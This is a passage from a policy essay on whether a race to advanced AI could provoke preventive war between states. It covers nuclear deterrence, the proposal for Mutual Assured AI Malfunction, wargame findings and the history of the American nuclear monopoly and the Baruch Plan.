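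Such evidence would be hard to interpret. AI systems cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and the rival explanations of OpenAI's prediction scores show how ambiguous even open data can be. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less data, so its government might miss a real intelligence explosion and do nothing, or attack because it mistakenly believed one was happening. It might also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers studying AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

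Katzke and Futerman turned these doubts into an argument against racing. Without trying to show that superintelligence would be decisive, they argued that anyone who wants to race because it would be must also expect the rival to see this and consider an attack. The rival might not attack for three reasons: it may not realise what is at stake, it may not know about the project, or it may believe that it can win the race itself. The first contradicts the assumption that states understand the technology, and Katzke and Futerman thought that a project of the necessary size probably could not stay secret. The third requires a race so close that nobody can be sure of winning. This is a good reply to people who are certain that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate. It has less force against someone who wants to move quickly for economic reasons and doubts that AI can overturn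 nuclear deterrence.

Speed matters too, because a slow shift leaves more time for bargaining. In the condition, d is lower when B's dominance is further away. If A cares 5 per cent less about each additional year, a d of 0.9 corresponds to a shift about two years off. With v at −0.5 and the other values unchanged, A would rather wait if the shift is more than about six years off. This assumes that B concedes everything in the meantime, and smaller concessions would make waiting less attractive. But A could use those years to catch up, and could still strike later. The decades that Chalmers was willing to defend would leave plenty of time to reach a deal, while the few months in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario would leave hardly any.

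Sarah Kreps, another contributor to Perry World House's collection, takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. The disagreement is partly about which of Fearon's two causes of war is more important. Openness could prevent a war that starts from a wrong guess, but it would not solve the commitment problem and might make it worse, because a rival that could see how far behind it was would also know how little time it had left to act.

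### Could the leader make its promise believable?

If B cannot bind itself, the obvious remedy is to find something else that would. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them as independent states. They identify two difficulties. A penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, because a new government may want different things and the old one may come to want dominance once it could achieve it.

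These difficulties rule out some of the usual ways to make a promise credible. States often show that they are sincere by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. This fails here because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack. It would willingly make the same sacrifice, wait until it was dominant and then do as it liked. Public promises are not much better, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may have no way of punishing a state that has become much more powerful than they are.

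Patell and Guest think a more promising option is for the United States to put valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. Even then, the assets would have to be worth more than world domination. The most ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, whoever gives the order. If it worked, the leader could not break its promise. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, rivals would have to check that no secret systems existed, and every system would have to pass the refusal on to the successors it helped design.

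Patell and Guest think a believable promise is difficult to achieve when the rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the rival has doubts. It may doubt that decisive superiority is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. If a rival were 80 per cent sure of each of these, and the three were independent, it would be only about 51 per cent sure of all three. That is well below the 72 per cent at which A would strike in the earlier example. An imperfect promise can therefore be useful, because it only has to preserve the rival's doubts.

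### Who would attack whom?

The fullest study of the question comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) listed factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from getting one.

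RAND later released the analysis as a report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted at length in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). The report names four main factors: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, the losses it would bring, and how inevitable they think conflict with the rival is. Most of these have a counterpart in the condition above. The danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change, and a lasting advantage for the first country. The danger falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

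In the finding about monopolies, the attacker is the country that is ahead, which is the reverse of Miller's scenario. The condition suggests a reason, though this is an inference that Burdette and Demelash do not make in their summary. A state with the more powerful AI may expect its attack to work better and retaliation to hurt less, so its p is higher and its c is lower. The state that has fallen behind has a stronger motive to attack but is less able to do so. The leader might also be able to keep its monopoly without attacking, for example by refusing to sell chips.

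Clark concluded from the report that if attacks become likelier when leaders believe in the power of AI, then telling leaders about that power may increase the risk of war. He still thought most people would consider it crazy not to tell them. The report suggested making attacks less effective by spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity. This would help the country that was ahead protect its work, but would not reassure the country that was behind.

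RAND suggested in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* that uncertainty about the size and nearness of the danger might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Mueller's example of such pressure is Japan, whose leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race could plausibly feel the same way. But he also gives reasons why they might not want to attack at all. They might be content to let the Americans get there first, and then use spies to copy the results and put them to better use.

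Fearon, whose 1995 article did much to explain preventive war, writes in the same collection as Mueller and Kreps. He considers it unlikely that a leader who came to believe in a successful nuclear first strike would plan a preventive one outside a crisis, because the operation would be complex, nobody could test it in advance, and the political gain would seldom justify the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A strike launched out of that fear would be preemptive, and AI could contribute to it simply by making both governments more nervous about their arsenals. A dispute over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious way for such a crisis to begin.

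### What players do in simulated races

Nobody has ever had to make this decision, but people have simulated it in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop radically transformative AI. An independent specialist asked the three lead facilitators what tended to happen over almost 200 hours of play.

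The facilitators reported that races often split the players into national blocs, with the losing bloc using military action to prevent the winning one from deploying its AI. This is close to what Miller predicted, though the summary mentions only "military actions", not nuclear strikes. The pattern fits less well with Burdette and Demelash's view that the holder of a monopoly is more likely to attack. But several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so many games had no monopoly to defend. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events, which supports Hanson's point about leaks.

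Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct military conflict. Their concern deserves some weight because they had watched dozens of groups handle the same problem. But their account depends on memory, and they do not report in how many of the 43 games the losers attacked. The players also all know that transformative AI is possible and may be close, which real leaders may not believe, and they do not face real retaliation if they order an attack.

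RAND's exercises are more useful for studying belief, because they let the players decide how seriously to take the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president. Intelligence agencies first tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as artificial general intelligence and asks for direct government support.

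Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and their judgements shaped their advice. Those who believed that the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and took more seriously the options that could undermine stability between the United States and China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The six groups had the same information about China's programme, so their differing advice modestly supports Mueller's claim that leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual rate of progress, although it does not show that any of the groups would have started a war.

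RAND has run many more of these sessions. Rich Girven wrote in its newsletter on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence that it held 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. Participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total, or about 13 players per two-hour session. Girven said the aim was to prepare rather than to predict, and two hours of discussion is a poor guide to what a cabinet would do over several frightening weeks.

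The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to regard an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Such an agreement would raise v, the value A places on life after losing the race. If it raised v from −0.5 to −0.2, A would no longer have a reason to strike, even though it would still expect to lose. The commitment problem would remain, because A would also have to believe that B would honour the agreement after winning.

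## Technical assessments: whether deterrence would hold

To disarm a nuclear rival and escape retaliation, a country has to find the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, destroy them and the fixed silos almost simultaneously, stop launch orders from reaching whatever survives, and shoot down any missiles that are still launched. Shulman and Armstrong thought a large enough lead in AI might make such a strike safe, but they didn't examine any of these tasks. Others have since analyzed them in some detail and reached different conclusions.

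Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, asked whether artificial general intelligence would end the deterrence that has kept the superpowers out of total war. In a commentary on the same question, the research group LawAI argued that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, and that if AI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

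### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose the rival has 200 warheads that are hard to reach, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, which is enough to destroy the centres of two large cities. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 200 | Chance that none is left |
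|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything could afford to miss only about one warhead in 1,900.

In practice the chances are not independent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed the argument in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the whole arsenal in the example might be on one boat. If there were ten boats with 20 warheads each, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of sinking each boat would have a 90 per cent chance of sinking them all, which is much higher than 13 per cent, but missing one boat would leave 20 warheads.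 Mistakes may also come in groups, since a decoy that fools the attacker's software in one ocean will probably fool it in the next.

Missile defence makes a disarming strike easier. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), the most detailed recent case that AI could make such a strike possible, lists missile defence among the requirements because a stronger defence allows a less thorough first strike. An attacker that destroyed 95 per cent of the 200 warheads on the ground or at sea, and intercepted 90 per cent of the remaining ten, would suffer one hit on average, but would have only about a 37 per cent chance of suffering none.

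According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would be so great that it would make no sense to talk of winning. American governments, however, have long followed a policy of damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a disarming strike safe, because a leader who expects smaller losses has less reason to hold back.

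### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mostly on low-frequency sound to find submarines. But shipping is making the oceans noisier, and submarines are getting quieter. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

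AI might help locate submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately: sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, and the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warned that a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably locate its submerged missile submarines. Pimpale proposed doing this with large numbers of radar satellites to look for wakes, and satellites with lasers to look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites could reveal its position only for a time.

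Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors could track missile submarines well enough. The drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy could also mislead the sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

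The Cold War provides some evidence for each side. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A country's submarines can therefore be less safe than their reputation suggests. Yet Winter-Levy says that even this long advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

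Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers plenty of images for training software to recognise them. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that narrows that area lets the attacker use fewer warheads.

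But the defender has cheap remedies, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or simply driving faster. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that AI may do more for deception than for detection, acting as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence to hold. Geist and other RAND researchers also examined the contest between hiding and finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026).

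This argument is strongest where deception needs no advanced technology, as with chicken wire over a road. If good deception requires good AI, the country with better AI may be better at both deceiving and detecting deception, and its lead would then matter.

### Silencing commanders and intercepting missiles

An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate rather than stop the weapons themselves. American nuclear command and communications consist of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI cannot do much to help an attacker destroy these bunkers. It could help more with cyberattacks, which Winter-Levy considers the most plausible way to disrupt command systems and also the hardest to assess.

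A cyberattack of this kind would probably need lasting access to the rival's networks, and every month of access brings a risk of discovery. The attacker could not test it on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

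Pimpale does not expect outright hacking to work either, but he thinks AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has done, could confuse or delay warning systems. A short delay could help an attacker, since many nuclear powers plan to launch when they detect an attack, before any warhead lands. Missiles fired from submarines on low, fast paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving even less time to respond.

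Pimpale expects AI to make the greatest difference in interception, by making interceptors cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would win. Pimpale thinks the leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States considered in the 1980s and gave up as too expensive. He forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

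The predicted tenfold cut in cost would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut.

Even the tenfold cut looks difficult on his figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent, and production and launches the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production and launches to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

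Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand, and military contracts involve extra paperwork that AI could do. These reasons support the expectation that weapons would become much cheaper, but they do not show that the balance between missiles and interceptors would reverse.

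Missile defense is technically difficult as well as expensive. A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in less than half an hour, usually with decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting missiles soon after launch, but at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. Winter-Levy estimated that one system under discussion in the United States would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

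### How long it would take to build

A lead of months is too short to build a constellation of satellites, even if AI designs it overnight. If a country needed 30,000 interceptors and could make and launch 1,000 a month, which would be extraordinarily fast, it would still need two and a half years, and other countries could watch it happen. During that time, a rival could build more launchers, disperse them, raise its alert level, or attack.

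Winter-Levy pointed out that if AI software suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence the United States already collects, rivals might not notice. Such an improvement is the most plausible way for a lead of months to become a military advantage. But it mainly threatens mobile launchers, because much of the data needed to find them already exists. To find submarines, the United States would first have to collect the data, using sensors that take years to install.

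A leader would also have to trust the result. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on that report would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation nobody had been able to test. Armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and they would have good reason to be slow here. Even so, Lalwani accepted that a very fast rise in AI capability "could really change the calculus".

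The two sides disagree less about timing than they first appear to. Pimpale expects weapons to be cheap enough by the mid-2030s, and his plan requires the leader to keep its advantage while it builds several enormous projects. Neither point suggests that a safe disarming strike would be possible within a few months of an intelligence explosion.

The leader might not be able to dominate its rivals without disarming them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would bring complete domination. Winter-Levy gives the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they have had little success in making it do things it strongly opposes. An AI-driven economic boom might likewise give a country enormous wealth but surprisingly little power over a rival that could still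 destroy its cities.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang took the possibility of a disarming lead seriously and looked for another kind of deterrence. In March 2025 they argued that states would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looked likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that nobody would try to race ahead if everyone expected this. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they urged the United States to make the threat explicit and expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

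The threat has several stages, known as an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop.

For deterrence to hold, states must be able to see what their rivals are building, data centres must be easy to damage, and the threats must be believable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought that the first two conditions probably held at the time, since training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They also noted that security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney,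 reviewing the debate later in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, concluded that a supporter of MAIM should not want AI companies to have the best possible cybersecurity.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to the comparison with the Cold War. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM bases peace on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that they meant the parallel mainly as a teaching aid, and that they prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison is fairer, but China and the United States can respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do.

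### Where to draw the line, and who could see it crossed

AI progress comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney asked which step China would respond to if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks draws the line at thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research. That answer depends heavily on the word "fully", because AI already completes a growing share of research at the leading companies with little supervision, and it is hard to say which percentage would justify an attack.

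Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and so far nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can work, but a power grid failure would be obvious, while a data centre running automated research may look the same from outside as one running customer service.

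Speed makes detection harder. David Abecassis argued that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. If so, rivals would probably have time to react. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the related objection that fully automated research is about the latest point at which to respond, so permitted work is very close to breakout. Delaney adds that if AI advances too slowly, the leader may never get a decisive advantage. MAIM is therefore most useful when AI advances fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to notice.

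Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Spies might provide the missing information, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues, however, that rivals' progress is too hard to observe. Both may be right, since a spy can steal a model and still have trouble judging what its successor will do.

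### Would sabotage stop anything?

Critics also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. If saboteurs spoil a training run, the developers can go back to the last saved version. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In two tabletop exercises about an AI race, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to put data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

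Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Protecting them would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on AI, and would reveal the country's intentions to rivals. They also say MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, if it slows the race and steers states away from the riskiest methods. This is reasonable, but it lowers the aim from preventing a dangerous lead to delaying one.

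The most serious problem is the credibility of the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued for RAND in 2025 that a state loses about as much by halting an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would cause this fear with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would reduce it. They are probably right about the cause, but it is much less certain that governments would keep to an agreed ladder in a crisis.

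The objection about escalation should trouble anyone who trusts in nuclear deterrence. If fear of nuclear retaliation stops China from bombing American data centres, nuclear deterrence is protecting a project that might one day undermine China's own deterrent.

Delaney, who helped write one of the early critiques, later gave rough probabilities for the steps in the argument: 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 per cent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, but they usefully correct the critics' own headline, since a one-in-four chance is far from negligible.

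The critics propose different alternatives. MIRI wants earlier and more visible red lines, based on chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects hard to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. A state cannot easily combine these last two proposals with MAIM, because dispersed and protected data centres would make sabotage fail.

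### Fear before capability

The dispute over MAIM offers little evidence on whether AI could find a submarine. Hendrycks and Khoja name possible superweapons, including better missile defences and very destructive cyberweapons, but do not show that any would disarm a nuclear power. The technical case rests mostly on work like Pimpale's, which suggests that a disarming strike is conceivable in the 2030s if one country keeps a large lead for years. This gives little support to the original 2011 claim that a lead of months might be enough.

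A weaker version of the early argument is much more convincing. States may start to act dangerously because they fear that their deterrents will fail, long before any rival could make them fail. Pimpale expects threatened states to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning. Winter-Levy, who thinks retaliation will remain possible, expects much the same and adds that governments might give junior commanders the authority to launch, in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders. Each precaution makes a disarming strike harder but also makes an accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) suggests tentatively, because it is still early, that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are less confident that they can retaliate.

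## Nuclear history as evidence: monopoly, preventive war and the failed plan for international control

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them too. Shulman and Armstrong imagined the winner of an AI race in a similar position, with sole control of a decisive technology and a hostile rival some way behind. Yet the United States neither disarmed its rival nor secured a treaty that would have kept individual nations from having the bomb. How much this counts against the early papers depends on why it did neither.

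### Four years of monopoly

Some prominent people wanted the United States to act while it could. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would let only firm and trusted allies have atomic weapons, and that if any other country began to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, quotes this passage as an early statement of a doctrine that many governments have held since.

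Others preferred an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought Stalin would probably give in. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should have to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

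President Truman did none of this, partly because he had so few bombs. Declassified US figures show 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The military stored them in pieces, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had recently won a war despite losing about 27 million people, and the committee did not expect the bombing to make it surrender or to leave the Red Army unable to overrun western Europe.

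Harmon's estimates support Shulman and Armstrong's view that the nuclear monopoly would have been very hard to preserve. But their claim that an AI monopoly would be much easier to preserve depends on the leader being able to disarm its rival, which nobody could have done with the bombs of 1949.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager describe American behaviour in these years as restraint in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), and see no reason to expect as much from whoever develops transformative AI. But avoiding a preventive war shows little restraint if a government lacks the means to win one. The early 1950s are a better test. The United States still did not attack, although by the end of 1953 it had over 1,000 nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union had perhaps 120, and few Soviet bombers could reach America.

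Calls for a preventive war became louder after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war that spring in a policy paper, NSC-68, arguing that an attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. It is hard to say which reason mattered more, but only the second would restrain a country that was sure of winning.

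The Americans also thought they had more time than they did. Groves had guessed that the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. This overestimate may have made the late 1940s safer, because a state that overestimates its lead feels less pressure to use it.

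The monopoly also gave the United States little power to coerce. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and he supplied the city by air for almost a year. The bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

### The Baruch Plan

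The most ambitious attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race began in March 1946, with a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The group did not think inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and every plant that could produce such material. Any such plant that the authority did not own would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

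Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the central idea of an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The change would happen in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

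Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The veto would remain. Soviet officials objected that an authority with a pro-American majority could interfere in their economy, and that foreign inspectors could spy on them. In 1947 they offered periodic inspections of atomic plants, but governments would still have owned the plants and the veto would still have applied to punishment.

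The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's terms by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet agreement.

The dispute over who would make concessions first was a severe case of the commitment problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and submit its research to outside control while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs and then trust that the Soviet Union was not building any. Even if both sides had carried out Baruch's plan in full, American scientists would have known from experience how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists would not.

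The argument about the veto mattered less than it seemed to. Acheson had advised against the punishment clause because punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rules. It is also doubtful that either government wanted an agreement badly enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

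An AI agreement might avoid part of this difficulty if states reached it before an intelligence explosion, because no country would yet have a decisive advantage to surrender. But the country that expected to win would still give up more than the others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly is worth reconsidering for AI, because it would need less invasive monitoring than rules for many national programmes. Countries would lose some sovereignty, however, which was one of the main Soviet objections in 1946. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, for instance, he still had nuclear ones. This record is discouraging for efforts to restrict the most advanced AI if nothing can substitute for it.

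### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Countries that feared a rival would build a nuclear bomb have sometimes tried to destroy its nuclear programme. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. British commandos failed to reach a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States missed some Iraqi sites because it did not know they existed or where they were.

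Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981 is the best-known peacetime case. The bombing destroyed the reactor, which France had supplied and international inspectors monitored, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq began to take the bomb much more seriously. Malin quotes the Iraqi scientist Imad Khadduri, who recalled that before the attack "we were only dabbling" and that large resources went into the programme over the next ten years. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that such attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, which fairly describes Iraq between 1981 and 1991.

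Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 had no such obvious drawback. The reactor was not yet running, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide what they were. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he feared the political reaction. Yet few leaders condemned Israel when it acted.

The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges by making them run at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued to enrich uranium. It did not go to war, though American prosecutors later blamed Iranian hackers for disrupting US banks. This is modest support for the view that states can sabotage a rival's project without starting a war, at least when the rival is much weaker.

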